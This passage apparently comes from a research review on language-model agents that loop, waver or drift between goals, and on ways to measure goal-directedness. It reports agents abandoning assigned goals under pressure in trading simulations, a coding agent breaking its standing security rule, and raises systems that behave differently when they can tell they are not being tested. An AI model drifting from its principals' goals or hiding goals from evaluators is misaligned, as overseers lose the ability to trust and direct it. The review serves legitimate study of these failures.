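Most of these results come from open models that are small or old by late-2026 standards, and there is less evidence on frontier models. Duan and colleagues tested two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on. Each got stuck repeating statements on about 0.3% of the problems designed to cause loops, and neither looped on AIME 2025.

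Looping still occurs in newer models. In a bug report titled *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user describes a model that checked its solution against one whole number after another until it ran out of tokens, without giving an answer. The user saw this in 3% to 5% of responses to logic and coding problems, though that is one person's experience with a preview version.

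## Language-model agents that switch between actions and objectives

Language-model agents can get stuck in loops, and some abandon the goal they started with. In such an agent, a program called a harness gives the model a task and a record of events so far. The model writes an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the record. These results ought to make a loop easier to notice than one in written reasoning, where the model gets no new information.

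### Two bars of soap

In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-only household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps per task. One task was to put two bars of soap in a garbage can. An agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, found two bars on a countertop and picked one up. It then tried to pick up the other while holding the first, and the simulator returned "Nothing happens." The agent put the first bar back, picked up the second, and put that one back as well. It stayed in this loop of picking up soap and putting it down for 41 steps, until it reached the limit, and never went to the garbage can.

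The agent could evidently carry only one object at a time, but the reply didn't explain this. Putting down the first bar was reasonable, since it let the agent pick up the second. But the agent then had one bar in its hand and one on the countertop, just as before, and still didn't carry either to the garbage can.

The agent most likely lost track of its progress. The two bars weren't rival targets, because the task required both and the order didn't matter. The instructions didn't conflict, and nothing in the trace suggests another objective. Asking for only one bar would probably have prevented the loop, but it would also have removed any reason to try to carry two, so it wouldn't show that the bars were competing.

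Wang and colleagues used test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights during the task, to address such loops. Every five steps, the model trains briefly on recent text from the same episode. If the agent is stuck, training on that text could reinforce the loop, so the method gives less weight to phrases that appeared in earlier updates. With this training, the agent made the same first eight moves, then carried the first bar to the garbage can and finished in 14 steps.

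In this example, the training prevented the loop from starting. At the usual rate of one update every five steps, the model had trained only once before its ninth move, on text from before the failed pickup. The special treatment of repeated phrases can't have caused this, because there were no earlier updates to compare with. A small change in the weights was apparently enough to change one decision.

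That fits another of their findings, that across episodes the changed actions were concentrated in low-margin decisions, where the model was less certain which action to take. A low margin resembles a small action gap, so near-ties may have contributed to the loops. But almost any small change to a model will alter its closest decisions first, so measuring the margin each time the agent put the soap back would be a better test. If the margin was still narrow at step 20, a near-tie could explain the loop, but if it had widened, the agent was confidently repeating a mistake.

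Most of Qwen3.5-9B's repeats were the same action twice in a row, so the soap loop is also not the most typical kind for this model. The model repeated its previous action 31% of the time and one of its last three actions 34% of the time. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 7% and 45%, which suggests that it more often alternated between a few actions.

### When the record of a failure invites a repeat

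An error message can make a small language model more likely, rather than less, to repeat a failed action. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate actions, the average probability of the one that failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the harness had recorded the attempt and the error.

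To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the action had worked. The acknowledgement still produced 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying the text in front of them rather than misreading the error. Telling them not to repeat the action didn't help, but replacing the exact text of the failed action with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

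Deleting the failed attempt and starting again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. This restores the situation that led to the mistake, so a model that chooses greedily repeats the mistake, much like a memoryless maze agent that returns to the same square.

If an agent repeats a failed action because it serves some other goal, changing the task should change how likely the agent is to choose that action. In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) tested this with LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. At 208 points in ALFWorld where an agent's action had just failed, they replaced the real task with ten others in turn and measured the probabilities LLaDA assigned to the failed action and a more useful one. The failed action was more probable whatever the task was, so a rival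 goal can't easily explain the repetition.

One remedy is to score each possible action by how well the model can predict the task from it. An action that the model favors regardless of the task then gains no advantage. At one setting, this method raised LLaDA's success rate in ALFWorld from 8.7% to 16.2%.

Agents can also alternate between failed attempts at the same solution. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes Gemma, an open Google model, writing programs in OCaml, which it handled poorly. When stuck, it often alternated between two or three broken versions of its code, resubmitting them unchanged. In one task this went on from turn 8 to turn 14, until the model identified the error and its original algorithm passed every test. The algorithm never changed, so the agent wasn't switching between rival plans. It lacked a piece of knowledge about OCaml, and removing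 one of the versions wouldn't have supplied it.

### Two goals in a stock-trading simulation

The agents described so far had one goal each. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a second goal is available. Each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) managed an imaginary investment fund. The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter, the agent received money and a list of stocks, some suited to one goal and some to the other.

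In one setting, the agent received news articles and emails favoring the other goal over 30 quarters, but none ordered it to adopt that goal. In another, the system prompt instructed the agent to pursue the other goal until the fund reached a certain target, then return to its main goal. This phase lasted 2 to 64 quarters, and the researchers then observed the agent for 10 more.

The drift score compares the share of available money that an agent put into suitable stocks in an undisturbed run with the share in the test run. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. A separate score measures unsuitable stocks that the agent should have sold after the temporary phase but kept.

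Under pressure from news and emails, agents told simply to maximize profits ended with drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, while those told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Because agents drifted in both directions, a fixed preference for one goal can't explain all of the drift. A stronger prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated it.

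Even with the stronger prompt, all the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially when they had to switch goals themselves after long phases with a temporary goal. Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after 64 quarters, with added pressure, it kept many stocks it should have sold and scored 0.72 for inaction.

These scores can't show whether agents went back and forth, because they add up purchases over time. Suppose three agents receive the same amount every quarter and would invest all of it correctly if undisturbed. One alternates between the two goals every quarter, another pursues the right goal for 15 quarters and the wrong one for 15, and a third splits its money equally between them every quarter. All three score 0.5. Averaging 20 runs hides more, since the same average could also come from half the runs drifting completely and half not at all.

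The agents' descriptions suggest compromise more than alternation. When the researchers asked the agents to state their goal after a switch without outside pressure, those that no longer stated the assigned goal almost always described a mixture of the two goals. An investor can compromise by owning some of each kind of stock, but the maze agent can't walk toward the cheese and the corner at once.

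Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they cleared the record after the temporary phase but left the portfolio alone, drift no longer increased with the length of that phase. Most of the drift also disappeared when they replaced the phase with meaningless text of the same length. Agents therefore seem to imitate their own earlier decisions. When the researchers replaced those decisions with random text, the agents did worse the more of it they saw. The researchers call this result only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant.

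### Newer models mostly follow one goal or the other

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiments with newer models and a score that can fall again if an agent recovers. When all the money is invested, the score is the share of it in the wrong stocks at that moment. Under pressure from news and emails, every newer model, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, stayed at or near zero for 30 quarters.

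Several of these models drifted when they took over from GPT-4o mini partway through and inherited a record full of its bad decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drifting in all versions of the experiment.

Other agents identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept their old stocks. In one run, Qwen3-235B recognized that it should now maximize profits and that two of its holdings were "prime candidates for sale", but didn't sell them because it had received no explicit order to do so. This kind of inaction can produce a middling drift score without any indecision. If an agent starts with $100 million in the wrong stocks and invests $10 million correctly each quarter, its score is still 0.5 after ten quarters, assuming prices don't change.

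The clearest evidence against alternation comes from a test in which researchers rewrote the system prompt. Agents pursued profits for 15 quarters, then the new prompt told them to minimize emissions instead. Over the next ten quarters, they almost always followed one goal or the other completely. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

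Models split in a similar way when given openly contradictory instructions. When the system prompt called for profits and the user message right after it called for low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently followed the user. The models differed in which instruction they prioritized, which is different from one agent wavering between the two.

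Menon and colleagues saw less stable behavior in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The drift score, which is the share of patient pairs in the wrong order, fluctuated more than it did in stock trading. Some of this fluctuation may come from the changing queue, because patients arrived and left at every step.

### A preference for security

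The best evidence of a learned preference for a rival objective comes from coding agents. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 programming tasks in a row, under a standing rule that favored one value over another. One rule required the agent to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of repeating the check before sensitive operations. The code's comments included arguments that this was unsafe.

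GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth task. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favored security and the comments argued for speed. The share of runs that broke the rule rose steadily to 100%, which also looks more like a one-way change than alternation. If agents were switching back and forth, some runs should still have been following the rule.

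Some of the comments amounted to orders, which complicates the interpretation. One told programmers in capital letters not to put passwords in the code, even though the standing rule required putting them there. An agent that obeyed the comment was resolving a conflict between instructions, and may have treated the comment as new information. Testing both directions helps distinguish this from a preference only if the comments on each side were equally persuasive, which is hard to guarantee.

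Saebo and colleagues also tried to separate deliberate violations from mistakes. They searched the code for signs of violations, and had another model look for violations that the agent had explicitly planned. For the login rule, both methods found the same rise in violations. For the password rule, the code search found a rise even when no comments argued against the rule, but the second method didn't confirm that these violations were planned. Those agents may have broken the rule by mistake.

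### Planning instead of acting

An agent can also fail to commit by planning and replanning while doing very little. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, call this analysis paralysis. They studied 3,908 attempts by 19 models to fix real software problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each attempt, without seeing whether the fix had worked, and scored from 0 to 10 how much the agent relied on internal reasoning instead of feedback. Four experts also scored 20 of the attempts, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

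Reasoning models' solve rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point in their average overthinking score, and other models' were about 16 percentage points lower. This is weak evidence that overthinking causes failure, because a less capable model may both overthink more and solve fewer problems.

A comparison between attempts at the same problem is more convincing. OpenAI's o1, set to use little reasoning, solved 21.0% of the problems in one attempt. Running it twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score raised this to 27.3%. Differences in problem difficulty or model skill can't explain this improvement. But the judge's scores may have reflected failure rather than overthinking, since it also gave high scores to agents that quit early.

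The score combines analysis paralysis, quitting early, and issuing several dependent actions without waiting for results, so it doesn't show how common paralysis is. It doesn't measure dithering either. Under the judge's instructions, an agent that keeps retrying similar settings and waits for feedback each time might deserve a 0. The soap-bar agent waited for every reply, so it might also have scored close to 0.

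The problem seems to lie more in ignoring what the environment reports than in the amount of reasoning. With high reasoning effort, o1 had an average score of 2.43, slightly lower than its 2.77 with low effort. Ignoring that feedback makes analysis paralysis closer to losing track of state than to a conflict between goals.

### A Pokémon player and a shopkeeper

Errors about the state of a task can last much longer when an agent works for days. In a public experiment that began in 2025, Anthropic's Claude models played a Pokémon game from the 1990s. One run took about 35,000 actions over roughly 140 hours to win three badges, according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*. People finish the whole game in about 26 hours on average.

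Claude had particular trouble with Mt. Moon, a maze-like cave. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, the project's lead developer describes a run in which Claude deliberately let all its Pokémon faint to get out. The game moved it to a nearby Pokémon Center. Claude wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave and deleted its notes on Mt. Moon. In another episode, described in *on getting unstuck*, Claude used a digging move that took it back to the entrance.

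Claude had a consistent aim and a false belief about where it was, though an observer who saw only the map might think it couldn't decide whether to cross the cave. Its notes could also make it too persistent. A comment on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes notes in which Claude recorded that it had thoroughly confirmed there was no way through on one side, and says the model never became impatient. Poor memory explains why it kept returning to the same places, but its disposition may explain why it took so long to question its approach.

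*Vending-Bench* (2025) reports a similar error in a simulated vending-machine business. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, and couldn't restock the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it was closing the business. The apparent change of objective followed from a mistake about a delivery. Correcting the mistake would test whether the agent still had the goal of running the business, because if it did, it should go back to selling.

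### How much depends on the model?

*ARLArena* (2026) describes shopping agents that keep opening a product page and going back, and suggests adding a separate record of the items they have visited. This should help if the agents repeat themselves because they lose track of what they have tried.

*DeLoop* tested how much such records matter, using Qwen3-8B on tasks that require a series of tool calls. The paper counts a loop whenever an agent repeats a call and gets the same result. The agent looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness replaced older events with summaries. The researchers also removed one completed call from the history and asked for the next action. The agent repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present.

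Memory therefore explains a great deal, but not everything. Even with summaries, in about a quarter of runs the agent repeated a call that was still in the record word for word. Wang and colleagues found something similar in ALFWorld. Training the model on summaries of its progress raised its success rate to 54.3%, but putting the same summaries in the prompt left it at 49.3%, no better than without them.

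Tools and prompts can also have large effects. In Cuadron and colleagues' study, o1 solved 29.1% of the software problems when it wrote its actions as ordinary text and 47.7% when it used its built-in tool-calling format, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. On another benchmark, the same change raised its result only from 36% to 41%, so the format may not account for the whole improvement. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only after they added a sentence explaining that its budget included the stocks it already owned. Some of the apparent drift was therefore a reasonable reading of an unclear prompt.

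The model still makes a large difference when the harness stays the same. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played Pokémon with extensive help, including data from the game's memory, a map of explored areas, regular summaries and a tool for Sokoban-like boulder puzzles. Different Gemini models performed very differently with the same help. Claude eventually finished its game as well, which *on getting unstuck* attributes partly to better tools but largely to more capable models.

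*DeLoop* also kept its summaries in place and trained the model to prefer the first non-repeating action after each repeated call over the repeated call itself. This cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%, well below the untrained model's rate with a full history. Its success rate hardly changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, so most of this model's loops probably occurred because it didn't know how to solve the task. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, which suggests that loops had been keeping it from finishing some tasks it could solve.

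## Measuring whether a wavering agent has a goal

Several researchers have proposed ways to measure whether an agent has a goal. Wavering complicates all of them, because an agent may head competently for one target, then turn and head just as competently for another.

### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two kinds of explanation for a path. An "agent", in their sense, has a goal and usually takes the best step toward it. A "device" has no goal and only reacts to its surroundings, by a rule such as "turn right when there is a wall ahead". They calculate how probable the path would be under each explanation:

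*p*(path | agent) = Σ *w*(*R*) · *p*(path | *R*)

*p*(path | device) = Σ *w*(*d*) · *p*(path | *d*)

*R* runs over possible rewards and *d* over possible devices. The weights *w*, called the prior, are how plausible the observer finds each reward or device before seeing the path. Langosco and colleagues use this test to define goal misgeneralization formally. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little of the intended reward but the agent explanation still fits its path better than the device explanation.

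Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a small grid with four colored balloons as the possible goals. Their devices respond only to the square ahead and their own last move. The scores in the table are negative logarithms, so a lower score means a better fit. A difference of 2.3 means the path is ten times as probable under the lower-scoring explanation as under the other.

| Path | Agent | Device |
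|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| Following the walls | 45.6 | 20.1 |
| Running in circles | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Random moves | 144.1 | 141.6 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 92.1 | 64.5 |
| The same path, if agents may switch goals | 30.3 | 64.5 |

The path in the last two rows counts as an agent's only if agents are allowed to switch goals; otherwise it counts as a device's. The version that allows switching assumes that an agent changes its goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), so switches should become rarer as the run goes on.

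Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on paths they had constructed in a 20×20 grid. Under that definition, direct paths, whether to the intended goal or to the wrong place, had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent's. Paths made mostly of random moves had a probability of 0.07. No path turned from one target toward another, so the check doesn't show how their test would treat dithering.

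### Back and forth between two squares

Suppose a corridor has cheese at its left end and a coin at its right end, and the observer considers these two goals equally likely. The agent can try to move in four directions. It alternates between left and right for 20 steps, starting with left.

Whichever goal the agent has, ten of its steps are right and ten are wrong. Orseau and colleagues average over every possible rate of mistakes, which gives the path a probability of

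1 / (21 · 184,756 · 3¹⁰),

or about one in 229 billion. The 21 comes from the averaging, 184,756 is the number of ways to place ten mistakes among 20 steps, and the 3¹⁰ reflects the three wrong moves available each time.

A device can produce the alternating path with just the rule "after a step left, go right, and after a step right, go left". Averaged over all possible rules, the steps governed by each half of this rule have a probability of 1/286, so the whole path has a probability of 1/81,796. The path is 2.8 million times as probable under the device explanation as under the agent explanation. Letting the agent switch goals would barely narrow this gap, because it would have to switch at every step. Ten straight steps toward the cheese have a probability of 1/22 for an agent and 1/286 for a device, which favors the agent 13 to 1.

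### Some reward always fits

The observer in this example considered only two rewards. Suppose a third reward is given for every step that reverses the one before. All 20 steps are then the best available, and the path's probability under that reward is 1/21. The observer now favors the agent explanation if they give this reward a weight of more than about one in 3,900.

The path does not determine that weight. The same method works for any path, since one can always define a reward function that rewards exactly the moves the agent made.

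The usual remedy is to give simpler rewards more weight, for example by halving a reward's weight for each extra bit in its description. One in 3,900 corresponds to about 12 bits. But the length of a description depends on the language used, and 12 bits isn't much. Orseau and colleagues noticed a related problem, that everything may look like an agent under one otherwise attractive prior for devices. They suggest squaring the agents' weights to compensate.

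Langosco and colleagues allowed one possible reward for each reachable square, which rules out a reward for reversing. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For a trained agent, it is sensible to consider only goals that its training could have produced, such as the cheese and the corner. The test then compares a few specific hypotheses, and its result depends on which ones are included. If none of them describes an agent that changes its target, a result of "device" may only mean that no single goal explains the whole path.

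### Bias and variance

Another approach is to run the same task many times and see whether the agent fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behavior is from the target, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

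Suppose an agent reaches the right target with probability *p*, and each attempt counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average result is *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals *p*. An agent that always goes to the wrong target has an incoherence of 0, and one that splits its attempts evenly between the right and wrong targets has an incoherence of 0.5.

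In this simple case, incoherence equals the success rate. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has an incoherence of 0.99, which means only that its rare failures are not systematic.

The measure is more informative when researchers divide the total variance over several tasks by the total error. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts at ten mazes. One always solves the same five and always fails the other five, so its incoherence is 0. The other solves every maze half the time, so its incoherence is 0.5. The measure can also compare agents that never succeed. If there are three wrong targets, an agent that always picks the same wrong one scores 0. An agent that picks among the three at random scores 1/3 on a version of the measure that squares the differences between probabilities.

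### What the Hot Mess experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts per task. For the software repairs, they applied the 0-or-1 calculation above to each automated test that the repaired program had to pass.

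Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the increase. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same.

A forum post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests instead that the pattern comes from the questions and not from the models. For many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two answers, while a long one could support almost any. This is a fair alternative, but it fits poorly with another result. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer arguments made more answers available, we would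 expect incoherence to rise. The result also fits poorly with the idea that length itself makes models inconsistent. Some attempts may instead run unusually long because something else went differently in them.

The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

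RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a different goal. This objection seems right, and it applies well beyond that experiment. Low incoherence shows that an agent fails consistently, which it can do without having a goal. A maze agent that always gets stuck in the same dead end has an incoherence of 0, and so does one that always goes to the wrong corner.

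RobertM also asks why anyone should be reassured by a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence is almost 1, but it rarely fails and might still be very good at doing harm. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this would be a much better position to be in. That is plausible if the error measures everything that matters. But low error on a test doesn't show how a system will behave when it can tell it isn't being tested, and RobertM's concern is partly about systems that hide their goals.

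High incoherence doesn't always indicate a fault. One commenter on RobertM's post noted that choosing at random is the best strategy in some games. Training with DReST rewarded coin-collecting agents for choosing at random between short and long runs, and they did so. If a researcher labeled the long run "correct", these agents would score about 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues provide good evidence that errors are less consistent in longer attempts, at least in the 2025 models they tested. This is much weaker evidence that advanced AI is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

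### Counting reversals

A co-author of the paper agreed in the comments on RobertM's post that "coherence" had been a confusing name, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The co-author also noted that the paper hadn't studied whether errors within a single transcript are consistent. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

Dithering happens within a single attempt, so this measure can miss it completely. If the researcher counts only the right-hand end of the eleven-square corridor as correct, with a reward at each end, two further measures help. The first is the number of reversals, where a reversal is a step in the opposite direction to the one before. The second is path efficiency, which is the length of the shortest route to where the agent ended up, divided by the distance it walked.

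| Agent | Incoherence | Average reversals | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks an end at random and walks straight there | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses left or right at random at every step | 0.5 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Always walks straight to the left end | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turns back six times, one step at a time, then goes to the left end | 0 | 6 | 0.45 |

The agent that chooses at random at every step takes 25 steps on average, and the shortest route takes five, so its efficiency is 0.2. It has the same incoherence as the agent that commits to a random end, even though the committed agent does not dither.

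Researchers can count how often a language model changes its stated answer, as Anthropic did for "sustained uncertainty". Hägele and colleagues used a similar measure, counting how often "Wait" appeared in the Qwen3 models' reasoning. Across model sizes, the general-knowledge questions where the word made up more of a model's reasoning also tended to have more incoherent errors. The science questions showed no clear relation. How often a model reconsiders within an attempt therefore doesn't reliably predict how much its answers vary between attempts.

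Reversals and path efficiency have limits too. An agent that usefully goes back to check something is counted as reversing, while an agent that stands still at a fork records no reversals. Recording how long the agent pauses and where it turns would catch some of these cases.

### Scores for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score an agent by how much better its actions can be predicted from a goal than from random guessing. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves toward it with probability *p*. The score is

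ln 2 + *p* · ln *p* + (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − *p*).

A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. When the goal is unknown, the method searches a set of possible goals and keeps the one that predicts the actions best. In a longer task, the total score is the sum of the scores for each step.

The corridor illustrates how MacDermott and colleagues' method would score an agent with two rival goals, a case they didn't test. Suppose the agent can move only left or right and has five steps, just enough to reach an end. If it chooses at random at every step, it scores 0. If it chooses only its first step at random and then keeps going in that direction, the first step adds nothing and each of the other four adds 0.69, for a total of 2.77. The score can therefore distinguish the two agents, which had the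 same incoherence. But the goal that best predicts the second agent's steps is "reach either end". Because the method always describes behavior with one goal, it can't show whether the agent has a single goal that either end satisfies or two influences that prevail at different times.

Here too, the score depends on which goals the researcher allows. An agent that moves back and forth between two squares scores close to zero if the possible goals concern only which end it reaches. If the researcher also allows goals about individual squares, a goal that values just those two squares predicts every move, and the agent gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic agent is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, and they recommend leaving actions out of the goals.

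An agent's behavior also gives less evidence of a goal when the goal is broad, because the agent could more easily reach it by accident. In a grid with a cliff, an agent that always took the best action scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when the goal region was largest.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

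(actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result),

where the achievable result is an estimate of how well the model would do if it used its abilities fully. They estimate it by testing each ability separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with errors of about 10%. Most models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness in at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements.

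This separation of ability from use works well for wavering agents. A researcher could test the agent with only the cheese, then with only the coin, and then with both. If it reliably reaches each target when that target is the only one present, but reaches neither when both are present, a general inability to get through the maze can't explain the failure.

The score can mislead, however. In the corridor, an agent that moves at random reaches one end or the other within ten steps about 22% of the time. An agent that shuttles between two squares never does, so its score is (0 − 0.22)/(1 − 0.22), or −0.28. Everitt and colleagues call a negative score "anti-goal-directedness", but this agent isn't avoiding the ends and may even have both as goals.

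Their experiments excluded runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100, and those runs are the most likely to contain loops. They also considered using the number of repeated measurements as a sign of persistence, but warned that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output. A high count could therefore reflect a loop rather than persistence.

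### Changing something and running the agent again

These measures can show that an agent wavers, but a researcher has to intervene to find out why. A forum post titled *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes two interventions for language models. When a model fails, the researcher first repeats the relevant instruction just before the decision. If the model then succeeds, it had probably lost track of the instruction. If it still fails, the researcher gives it a way to ask for more information. Only failures that persist after both changes count as evidence of a problem with the model's values. The post predicts that few will persist, but reports no results.

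Removing one target can't distinguish competing influences from a value tie, because the agent needs two targets to dither under either explanation. Changing one value slightly is more informative. In the invented maze where the cheese's pull fell from 2.5 to 2.0 as the path led around a wall, the agent would turn back for any corner pull between those two numbers, so a small change usually wouldn't stop the wavering. A small change is much more likely to stop wavering caused by a tie. With a gap of 0.019 between the values of two actions and errors of 0.01 in each estimate, making the better action 0.002 more valuable would stop the agent from turning back.

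Researchers can suppress an internal representation to test whether a particular influence matters without changing what is in the maze. MacDermott and colleagues expect that, once researchers understand networks well enough, methods based on a network's internals will handle distribution shift better than scores based on behavior. Similarly, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behavior alone becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable.

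The table gives the result each explanation predicts if only one cause is at work. A combination of causes would make these predictions less distinct. "Useful turning" means that the agent turns back to gain time or information.

| Change, with a case it comes from | Competing influences | Value tie | Control failure | Useful turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one target (the cheese maze) | Goes straight to the other target | Goes straight to the other, unless the tie was between routes | Keeps wavering | Continues if the agent still needs time or information |
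| Change one value slightly (the corridor) | Usually keeps wavering, perhaps turning at a different place | Stops once the gap exceeds the errors | Little change | Little change |
| Add memory and train the agent to use it (the guessing game) | Continues unless training also rewards commitment | Can stop, if the agent learns to keep its first choice | Stops if missing memory was the cause | Fewer repeated checks |
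| Sample instead of choosing greedily (reasoning models) | Continues, but less regularly | Usually escapes a loop quickly | Escapes slowly if the agent is confident in its mistake | No improvement, and perhaps worse results |
| Allow waiting time (Sokoban) | Little change, unless the influences settle over time | Stops if the network can settle on one option while it waits | Little change, unless the agent was acting on an unfinished calculation | Stops if the agent needed time, but not if it needed information |
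| Suppress one internal representation (the cheese vector) | Goes straight to the target that the other influence favors | Goes straight to the other target, if the representation stood for one of the two | Little change | Worse results, if the representation guided the turns |
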